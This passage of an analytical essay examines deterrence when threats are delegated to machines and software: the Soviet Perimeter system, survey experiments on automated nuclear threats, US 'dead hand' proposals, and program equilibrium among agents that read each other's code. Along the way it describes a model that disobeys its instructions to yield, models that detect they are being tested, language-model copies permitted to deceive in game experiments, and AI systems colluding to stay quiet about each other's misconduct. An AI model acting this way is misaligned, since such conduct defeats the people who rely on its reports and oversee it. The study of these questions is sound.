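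One in six is a low threshold, but the challenger still needs a reason to believe that *x* reaches it. Suppose every defender displays a machine and nobody outside can tell whether it has an override. If 20% of challengers attack regardless, an irresolute defender without an override loses 30 when attacked, or 6 on average. With a hidden override, it would yield and lose 20 when attacked, or 4 on average. Every irresolute defender would therefore install one. A challenger that works this out puts *x* at zero and attacks, as it would if there were no machines. Inspection may not solve the problem, because an inspector could miss a hidden override.

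Deterrence can still work if Katz's exception applies. Some defenders may leave out the override for reasons unrelated to deterrence, for instance because a human would be too slow to stop an incoming missile. If 15 of the 90 irresolute defenders do this, they and the 10 resolute ones make up 25% of the total. The challenger then stays away from all 100, including the 75 with a hidden override.

### From fixed rules to learned models

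A fixed rule leaves little doubt about what the agent would do. Anyone who knows the rule "fire if a ship crosses this line" and the positions of the line and the ship can work out the result. A learned model's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so a challenger may read "fight if attacked" in its instructions and still have to predict whether it will comply. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that advanced AI systems could remain about as opaque as human brains, and that even an interpretable system may not be predictable in a particular bargaining situation, especially to a less capable or hostile observer.

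Suppose a model with these instructions would fight with probability *c*. If *c* is 90%, the model deters the challenger only if the challenger believes there is at least a 19% chance that the model is on and has no override, compared with 17% for a fixed rule. If *c* is 50%, the required chance rises to 38%. If *c* is below 25%, the model can't deter the challenger even if everyone knows that no human can intervene.

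An agent is useful for commitment only if it will act against what its principal wants at the moment of decision. A model that works out that an irresolute operator would rather lose 20 than 30 may disobey its instructions and yield on the operator's behalf. Koçkesen and Ok's weak contract has the same flaw. It aligns the delegate's incentives with the responder's, so the responder gains nothing she could not get by bargaining in person.

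People can test a model in ways that they can't test a general. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are easy to duplicate. A challenger could put copies through simulated attacks, each copy having no memory of earlier trials. A model that would fight less than 25% of the time has less than a 2% chance of fighting in three out of three trials. Showing that a model would fight at least 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of error, takes about 14 trials that all end in a fight.

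Such tests are informative only if the model behaves in a simulation as it would in a real attack. The defender may also be unwilling to hand over a copy, because a challenger could try thousands of attacks on it and then use one that provoked no response.

The model that the challenger tested may also not be the one in charge when the attack comes. The defender can retrain it, replace it or add a line to its instructions without anyone's agreement. The tough delegate's contract, by contrast, could survive because she needed the responder's agreement to change it, and the responder couldn't see the offer. A defender can change a fixed rule just as freely, but an outsider can compare two short rules line by line, while a small change in training may alter a model's conduct in a way that only new tests would reveal. Keeping humans in the loop, which Hammond and colleagues list among the possible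 remedies for rigid or mistaken commitments, can add to the doubt because a human can override the threat.

With the running game's original stakes, the model has to fight only one time in four, and a few good tests could establish that it would. The larger problem is that tests on a copy cannot show that the defender will still be using the same model, with no override, on the day of an attack. If the challenger stands to gain 120, the model must fight at least 80% of the time even when nobody can override it, so its reliability becomes a serious obstacle too.

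## Automated threats: are they believed, and what do errors cost?

An automated threat is one that a machine would carry out without a further human decision. The Soviet Union came close to building one in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system, which some called Dead Hand, would have launched the country's surviving nuclear missiles if an American attack had killed its leaders.

### What Perimeter checked

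Soviet leaders had reason to fear such an attack. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, said that President Carter had signed a directive in 1980 that made the Soviet leadership a target, and that American officials leaked this part so Moscow would know. The Kremlin also feared that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to install in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

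*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how Perimeter worked, based on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped build it. The system lay dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack came for between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down, since somebody was presumably still alive to give orders. If the lines were dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. On that person's order, command rockets would take off and radio launch codes to the surviving missiles.

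Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Yarynich said that the Soviet high command had rejected several fully automatic designs, and that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to. When Thompson asked what he would have done, Yarynich replied that he could not say. Hoffman agrees that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation and found it too risky. But *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports a 1992 interview in which General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would have set the system off without anyone pushing a button. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) infers from declassified interviews that the system may have been fully automatic, but adds that some people questioned whether it was ever fully deployed.

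Korobushin may have been talking about the crews at the missile silos. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that the command rockets could fire the missiles without those crews, but that a small team at the radio station still had to carry out certain mechanical procedures. This reading would reconcile most of the accounts, but the notes of Korobushin's interview do not make clear whether he meant the silo crews.

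### Why keep a deterrent quiet?

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, it was a rehearsal of Perimeter, in which a command rocket relayed the order that fired the other missile. The demonstration might have helped deter the United States, but the Americans tracking it didn't recognise the system. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson he had never heard of Perimeter. The lead Soviet arms negotiator of the time had not heard of it either.

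A secret threat can't deter anyone, as the title character of *Dr. Strangelove* complains about a fictional Soviet doomsday machine. Thompson gives two explanations for why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. One is that they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Hoffman guesses the same, but admits he has no proof. The other, which Thompson heard from Yarynich and a former Soviet space official, is that Perimeter was there to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar warning, and who may be dead in ten minutes, has to launch now or perhaps never. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait to see whether the warning is false, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival.

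Only the Soviet leadership had to know about the system for it to serve that purpose. This explanation comes from men recalling their own side's work a quarter of a century later, but it accounts for the secrecy better than deterrence does.

The previous section's case for delegation started with a defender that would not want to carry out its threat. Soviet leaders, however, meant to retaliate and feared they would be unable to. Perimeter therefore shows that a state will hand part of a nuclear decision to a machine, but not that a machine makes a threat believable when the defender is reluctant to carry it out. The United States addressed the same fear mostly with people. It kept aircraft aloft whose crews had the authority to launch, and Thompson notes that it told the Soviets about them.

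### The Estonia experiment

No state has openly used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so the evidence on whether people would believe one comes from surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that such a threat ties a leader's hands more tightly than a public warning does. After a public warning, someone still has to decide whether to launch, and launching may be suicidal. That risk has no effect on whether a computer launches unless its programmers make it a factor.

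British respondents read a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision himself, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military. Others read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, with a computer making the final decision. They also read that intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

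Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment with a milder text, which left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. They used the milder text again with members of Parliament. Because they could recruit only 117 MPs, each one read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one:

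| | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

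In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary one. Even so, 42% to 47% of respondents supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. It did neither, perhaps because any nuclear threat from Russia already had those effects.

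Puzzlingly, the MPs were readier to give way to the automated threat, even though they thought a nuclear launch no more likely under it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge. For example, an MP might put the chance of a launch at 39% in both cases but think the true figure for the machine could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, and so plan for 70%. Some defences of ambiguity over Taiwan depend on the same pessimism about unknown odds. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that the MPs may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down if the threat came from an unprecedented machine. The survey did not test either explanation.

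The two versions differed in what would trigger a response as well as in who was in charge. Putin's threat concerned attacks on his forces in Estonia, but the automated system would respond to a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, with no location specified. Some respondents may have thought a launch or an accident more likely simply because the trigger was broader.

### Believing that the machine is on

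In the scenario, British and American intelligence had told respondents that the system was real, so the study did not test the hardest part of using such a threat, which is convincing others that the system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare both threats in a strong form, and left the effect of doubt to later research.

Even with that help, the effect was modest. A commitment that nobody could undo would bring the chance of a launch close to 100%, but the MPs put it at 39%. If the 12.3-point effect found among the public shrinks in proportion to belief, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the system exists would raise their estimate by only about 6 points.

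Outside a survey, there would be plenty of doubt about whether a threat was really automated. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that some American officials were reluctant to believe in the Soviet bomb even after aircraft with paper filters had collected radioactive traces of a secret test, and software leaves no such traces. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for a wider readership, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a state is unlikely to show its source code to an enemy looking for weaknesses, and that if automation brings any advantage, states have a reason to claim it falsely. They think such a claim could still be believable if the state was losing a war, if its ruler was known to distrust his generals, or if spies supported it.

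They add that the other side need not be certain that the system exists, and that a reasonable chance might be enough to deter it. The running game supports this for modest stakes, where a challenger who believed there was a one-in-six chance that the machine existed was deterred. Their surveys provide no evidence for it, because no respondent was left in doubt about whether the system existed.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the side making the threat, because a frightened opponent may back down. But an accident can happen even if the opponent backs down, so this fear strengthens the threat only if backing down makes an accident less likely, for instance because the threatening state would then switch the system off. In the running game, a challenger that expects an unprovoked strike with probability *q* stays out only if the chance of a fight after an attack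 is at least 25% + 0.75*q*. If automation adds 13 points to *q*, the required chance rises by about 10 points, which cancels most of a 12.3-point gain in credibility.

### The price of a false trigger

A false trigger is an automated response set off when the forbidden act has not occurred. Suppose an irresolute defender faces a 5% risk of attack each year. If it yields when attacked, it loses 20, as before, so its average loss is 1 a year. It could instead install a machine that always fights, but it would now lose 1,000 in a war, not 30. Let *r* be the yearly risk of an attack once the machine is running and *f* the yearly risk of a false trigger. Either event starts the war, so the average loss with the machine is 1,000(*r* + *f*) a year. This is less than 1 only if *r* + *f* is less than 0.1%.

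The machine thus has to prevent at least 49 in 50 attacks even if it never makes a mistake. If it prevents 99 in 100, which leaves an attack risk of 0.05% a year, it can trigger falsely at most once in 2,000 years. The limit on the combined risk from attacks and false triggers depends on how bad the war is. It would be 3.3% a year with the running game's original loss of 30, and 0.01% with a loss of 10,000.

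No defender could establish such a low rate from experience. Being 95% confident that a machine's false-trigger risk is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years of observation without a false trigger. Engineers have to estimate the risk from the machine's parts instead. Suppose a machine launches only if three separate checks agree, and each wrongly passes one false alarm in ten. If their errors are independent, one false alarm in a thousand gets through. But if an event that fools one check fools each of the others half the time, one in forty gets through. For example, an earthquake that damages a nuclear reactor could shake the ground, release radiation and cut the telephone lines, fooling checks that monitor all three.

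Perimeter's designers reduced the risk by leaving the system off. When Hines's team asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, he answered that it was to be activated only in a crisis. A system that is on for 1% of the year can have a false-trigger rate a hundred times higher than one that is always on, and the yearly risk will be the same. Leaving the system off reduces the risk less if errors are more common in a crisis. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but he was sure that a crisis increased it.

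When war would be very destructive, the threatened response also doesn't have to be certain. If the challenger would lose 1,000 in the war too, and gain 10 if the defender yields, a 1% chance of war is enough to deter it. A defender whose machine fought 1% of the time would lose about 30 on average in a real attack and 10 in a false alarm. If the chance of an attack fell to 1% a year, the defender could then have a false alarm about every 14 years and still do better than by yielding. With a machine that always fought, it would lose an average of 10 a year from the remaining attacks alone. This is Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, so the odds again have to be outside the defender's control.

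### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz, who recount the case, say that a report could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation.

Suppose a machine that launched on such warnings would receive one convincing false alarm every 40 years. Its false-trigger risk would be 2.5% a year, 25 times the limit worked out above, and the defender's average loss would be 25 a year, against 1 for yielding. An officer who caught nine out of ten false alarms would reduce the average loss to 2.5, still more than the loss from yielding. He would have to catch at least 24 out of 25 to bring it down to 1.

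However, Petrov's alarm would probably not have set off Perimeter, had it existed then. The satellite report was false, so there were no explosions on Soviet soil, and the lines to the General Staff were working. A system that waits for explosions makes fewer errors than one that reacts to signs of a launch, but it cannot respond until the first strike has landed. The system in the Estonia scenario reacted to launches and aircraft, which is the more dangerous kind of trigger.

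Adding a human also means that someone can again override the threat, though the threat can still be credible if the stakes are modest. Even an officer who can decide only whether an attack is real, and not whether to retaliate, can avoid starting a nuclear war by calling a real attack a false alarm.

Another officer might not act as Petrov did. People tend to trust computers too much (automation bias), and they may have no time to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock-market value within minutes. The market recovered, but there would be no similar recovery from a nuclear launch.

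Speed was also a central concern in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research organisation RAND that predates today's language models. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues studied crises in which both sides use autonomous systems. They conclude in the abstract that machine decisions can lead to unintended escalation, because machines act quickly and do not understand a situation as humans do. Deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people, but it may now also depend on machines understanding people, and a defender's signal of restraint is useless if the software on the other side doesn't recognise it. They recommended more wargames, exercises in which people play out a conflict. These can reveal ways in which a crisis might go wrong, but not how often it would.

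### Should the United States build one?

The best-known proposal for an automated nuclear response is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), by two American specialists in deterrence. Its argument starts with the time a president has to react to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes for those launched from land and 15 for those launched from submarines, and a hypersonic cruise missile may leave six. New weapons that are hard to detect could also destroy the command system before anyone has used it. An adversary that expects this may think it can strike first and escape retaliation.

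Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, and accept being hit before it retaliates. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could place fast weapons near its adversaries' borders, so that they faced the same danger and might agree to arms control. The article takes its title from the proposal to have artificial intelligence detect an attack, select a response that the president approved in advance, and direct the forces.

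They are less committed to it than the title suggests. They concede that AI has many failures and that a system that learns by trial and error has no nuclear wars to learn from. They say their main concern is the shrinking time, whatever the remedy. Lowther later wrote, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), that the response had been mostly critical.

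Five years after the first article, Lowther and McGiffin set out a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, a new president would work through a set of attack scenarios and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and carry out the chosen response. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and any disagreement would go to a human. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

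That last step avoids the secrecy that made Perimeter useless as a threat. But a switch that turns the automatic mode on can also turn it off, so the adversary has to guess whether the president would use the switch in the few minutes available. Having several algorithms agree helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, and algorithms that learn from the same sensor data may make the same errors.

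The false-trigger calculation is more favourable to this proposal than to an automated threat over territory, because the loss from a nuclear first strike is far greater than 20. Suppose the loss is 800 even if the United States never replies, and 1,000 in a full war. If the risk of such a strike were 5% a year, automation would reduce the expected loss as long as remaining attacks and false triggers together stayed below 4% a year. If existing forces already hold that risk to 0.1%, the limit is 0.08%. A machine that halved the risk of attack could then add no more than 0.03% in false triggers, or about one every 3,300 years. The proposal is therefore strongest if present deterrence is failing badly, and Lowther and McGiffin infer from the weapons that Russia and China are building that it may be.

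Critics of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal give more weight to errors. RAND lists a false indication from Russia's Perimeter ("Dead Hand") system as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz add that hackers could try to start a war through an automated system, and that learned models are harder to check than Perimeter's fixed rules. Johnson, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, argues that software that replaces human empathy and intuition in nuclear decisions will make crises less stable. The best argument against the proposal may be one of the alternatives it lists, which is to build forces that can survive a first strike. Such forces also remove the need to decide within six minutes, without adding false triggers. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend them for that reason, although Lowther and McGiffin point out that they would require a radical change to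 American plans.

### Pledges to keep a human in control

Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. Russia also appears to have kept Perimeter. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (Reader Supported News).

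Schwartz and Horowitz report that, as of August 2026, Washington and Beijing had an informal understanding not to automate nuclear decisions. They propose a binding agreement among more of the nine nuclear-armed states. Each state would also write the agreement into its own law, and any state caught building an automated system would face sanctions. They concede that verifying compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible.

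A ban of this kind may still be easier to keep than most unverifiable ones. A state that wants to coerce others with an automated system has to tell them about it, and would then be admitting that it broke its word, even if it were bluffing. The ban would do less against a system like Perimeter, which its owners kept secret and wanted partly for their own reassurance. A promise of human control might not even forbid such a system. If Yarynich's account is right, Perimeter left the final decision to an officer alone in a bunker, who would have had strong reason to believe that his country had just been destroyed.

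## Agents that can read each other's code

So far, a challenger facing an automated defence has had to guess what the software would do. If both sides delegate to software, each could instead show the other its program before anyone acts. Game theorists model this as a game in which each player submits a program, each program receives the others' text as input, and the programs then make the moves. They call a set of submitted programs a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own program.

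### Cooperating only with a copy

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

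Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how readable programs can change this, although others had found the same method as early as 1984. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

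The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, that an extra space would make both programs defect. So would writing the rule in one of them as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a changed comment, a note in the code that has no effect on what the program does. Two companies writing their software separately would first have to agree on the exact text. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, contained such words and defected anyway.

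### Proofs and simulations

More robust programs respond to what the other program would do, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and defect if they find none.

When two of these programs meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the apparent circularity. If a system of axioms can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. The result still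 holds if the programs search only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed simulation instead. A program could run its opponent and copy what it does, but if the opponent did the same, the chain of simulations would never end. His program therefore cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last one cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 4 with probability 5% and 1 otherwise, or 1.15 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation remains a best reply as long as the probability of cooperating outright is at most two in three.

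The table shows what each kind of program does:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares texts | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Searches for a proof | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Searches for a proof, prudent version | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
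| Simulates, with a 5% chance of cooperating outright | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

The prudent version also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It can therefore exploit a program that always cooperates and get 4 instead of 3. Oesterheld proves that the proof-searching and simulating programs cooperate with each other, although the prudent version must allow for the simulator's small chance of cooperating with any opponent. Players who choose different methods can therefore still cooperate, unless one of them chooses a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

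### Good and bad outcomes

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a more general result that programs can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided it gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. That minimum is the most a player can get when all the others try to hurt it. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. As before, the programs compare texts. If all the texts match, each program plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to its minimum.

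Some of these outcomes are bad for both players. Suppose both programs cooperate with a copy only 10% of the time and always defect against anything else. Each player gets 1.2 on average and would get at most 1 by switching alone, so neither switches, even though both would get 3 if they always cooperated. Other outcomes favour one player. If A cooperates half the time and B always does, A gets 3.5 on average and B gets 1.5. B accepts this because A's program would otherwise always defect.

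In the running game, an irresolute defender can limit its loss to 20 by yielding, and the challenger can guarantee itself 0 by staying out. Programs can therefore support full deterrence, in which the challenger stays out and neither side loses anything. They can also support outcomes in which the challenger always attacks and the defender yields, or in which the challenger attacks half the time, gaining 5 on average while the defender loses an average of 10. The defender accepts this last outcome because the challenger's program would otherwise attack every time, and the challenger doesn't attack more often because the defender's program would then fight. Readable code makes the challenger's threats credible as well as the irresolute defender's, and the theorem doesn't determine which side will prevail.

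Simulation can't always achieve as much as comparing texts. With three players, each program runs two others, each of which runs two more. If each run has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which synchronises their simulations. The programs can then support any outcome that gives every player more than its minimum. They also prove that without a shared list, simulation cannot support every outcome the folk theorem allows.

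### What language models wrote

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that randomise, which is a drawback for programs that simulate their opponents and for threats that leave something to chance.

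In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group was allowed to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten moves, and before each new match, each copy could read the other's last program and rewrite its own. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever its opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

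The models that had to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program. Those allowed to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. Another language model, GPT-4o, made these classifications. The deceptive programs did not substantially outscore their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change if the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the initial mix.

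The experiment shows that language models can play such games, but it is weaker evidence on whether readable code makes them cooperate. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and came to rely on the history of play, much like tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy can sustain cooperation in repeated games even if the players can't read each other's code, but it depends on a history of play that a one-off crisis doesn't provide.

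### When programs are only partly visible

Cooperation between programs can be collusion against the people who rely on them, as when two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct both prefer to keep quiet. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) asked how much such systems need to know about each other to collude.

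They worked out what each pair from a set of eight simple programs would do in a prisoner's dilemma, and had a computer check the proofs. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal code, but the checker accepts only valid steps. One of the eight was the proof-searching program described above, and another cooperated unless it found a proof that its opponent would defect. The second program's more trusting default leads to less cooperation. When these two programs meet, the first defects and the second cooperates, and two copies of the second defect against each other. Löb's theorem explains this mutual defection too, because a proof that both copies defect would make both defect.

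When the programs could read each other fully, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended in full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a signal about its opponent's identity. They measured visibility from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

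Cooperation appeared suddenly as visibility increased. When programs had to be 80% sure and the signal was about behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a visibility of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50% sure needed a visibility of 0.14, or 0.07 if the signal was about the source code, and programs that had to be certain needed full visibility. These figures depend on the eight programs and on the rule for using the signal. Two of the outcomes also assume an answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and if that answer is wrong, there is no longer a single threshold.

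A theorem in the same paper does not depend on those choices. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which the players don't randomise over programs are those of the original game, so both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Partial visibility helps only if it exposes the change that matters. A defender could publish nearly all its code and gain nothing if the hidden part contained an override, for the same reason that a secret contract with a delegate often fails to bind.

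### Can anyone read a neural network?

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that other agents can't make sense of these numbers, so publishing them does not make the network a readable program. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything about what a large network will do may be difficult or impossible.

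The other two methods need less understanding. Anyone can check whether two files of weights are identical, so two copies of one model with the same instructions could recognise each other, though a little extra training of either copy would break the match. Simulation works on any network that the other side can run, but it has the same drawbacks as testing a copy of a model before a crisis. A language model may detect that it is in a test, whereas in the theory a simulated program can't, because it receives the same kind of input as the real one.

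The network can also write a short program to act for it, as in the experiments with Kimi K2. Lin and colleagues developed a method where a language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly improves its own program in response. It worked well in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but players in these settings have little reason to threaten or deceive each other. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the instructions that people give to language models as the programs. Other agents can read these instructions even if they can't read how the model responds to them.

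Both options raise the earlier problem of showing that the published program is the one making the decisions. In the experiments, the software running the game guaranteed this. Between rival states or companies, some outside party or technical safeguard would have to guarantee it.

### Racing to commit first

In the basic model, everyone submits a program at the same time, but real agents may be able to choose when to commit. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that this could lead to disaster among agents he calls consequentialists. These agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malicious act.

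If an agent gives way to a rival that has already committed to an aggressive demand whenever fighting would be worse, its rivals can predict this, and each gains by committing first. An agent that stops to think may find that another has already committed, so it has a reason to commit before it understands the situation. If several agents do this, their commitments may clash, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels. The race to commit may be faster when agents can read each other's code, because a commitment can take effect as soon as the other side reads it.

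An agent could avoid being exploited by refusing to give way to commitments designed to exploit it. If its rivals can see this policy in its code, they gain nothing by rushing to commit first. But the policy is itself a commitment, and it must be in place and visible before a rival commits. The agent also needs a view of what is fair. If one agent refuses to accept less than 60% of a prize and the other refuses to accept less than 50%, they will fight even though neither meant to exploit the other.

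A rule could also delay commitments, so that each side sees what the others have announced and can withdraw before anything becomes binding. This would prevent clashes that occur because agents don't know about each other's commitments. But somebody would have to enforce the delay, and agents might race to announce first instead.

Advanced AI systems may be clever enough to see the danger and avoid it, as some people expect, but skill at solving other problems does not guarantee skill at this one. Developers or earlier systems may also have locked in bad commitments already. The argument that agents will race to commit is only theoretical. It shows why some agents would want to commit quickly, but not how often real systems could bind themselves so firmly.

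### Bargaining without an equilibrium

In June 2026, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* set out a looser model for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Before bargaining begins, two agents can make partial commitments, wait and think, or open and close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Once each agent knows the other's program, the programs specify the agents' demands and what the agents will do if those demands are incompatible.

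Agents in this model have options between a rigid demand and surrender. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise refuses to take less than half. An agent that can't yet bind itself to the program it wants can also avoid learning what the other has committed to. If Alice does this, Bob gains nothing by committing early to influence her, much as Schelling's bargainer benefits from being unreachable. But Bob may do the same, and both may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

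DiGiovanni's largest change is to drop the assumption that the agents reach an equilibrium. If Alice demands 50% and Bob demands 70%, they may fight. In the folk theorem, such a fight can last only if it leaves both with at least their guaranteed minimum, but in DiGiovanni's model it can happen because one of them misjudged the other. This is more realistic for agents that meet once and have had no chance to learn, but it also means the model so far predicts little about how often they will fight.

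DiGiovanni still assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, drops the second assumption. In their model, each side's program can make both its actions and its release of private information depend on the other side's program.

An example shows why the condition matters. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. There is a 20% chance that A is strong. A strong A would win a war 70% of the time, and a weak A would win 30% of the time, so war is worth 50 to a strong A and 10 to a weak one. B's best offer is 10. A weak A accepts it, but a strong A fights, and the war leaves B with 10 on average.

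A strong A could prove its strength by showing B its plans, but suppose this would cut its chance of winning to 50%. War would then be worth only 30 to A, and B could offer just 30. So a strong A keeps quiet and fights. Now suppose A's program reveals the plans only to a program that is bound to offer 65 in return. By avoiding war, B gets 35 instead of 10 and A gets 65 instead of 50. B's program has to be bound before it sees the plans, because afterwards B would rather offer 30.

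### A harmless target for threats

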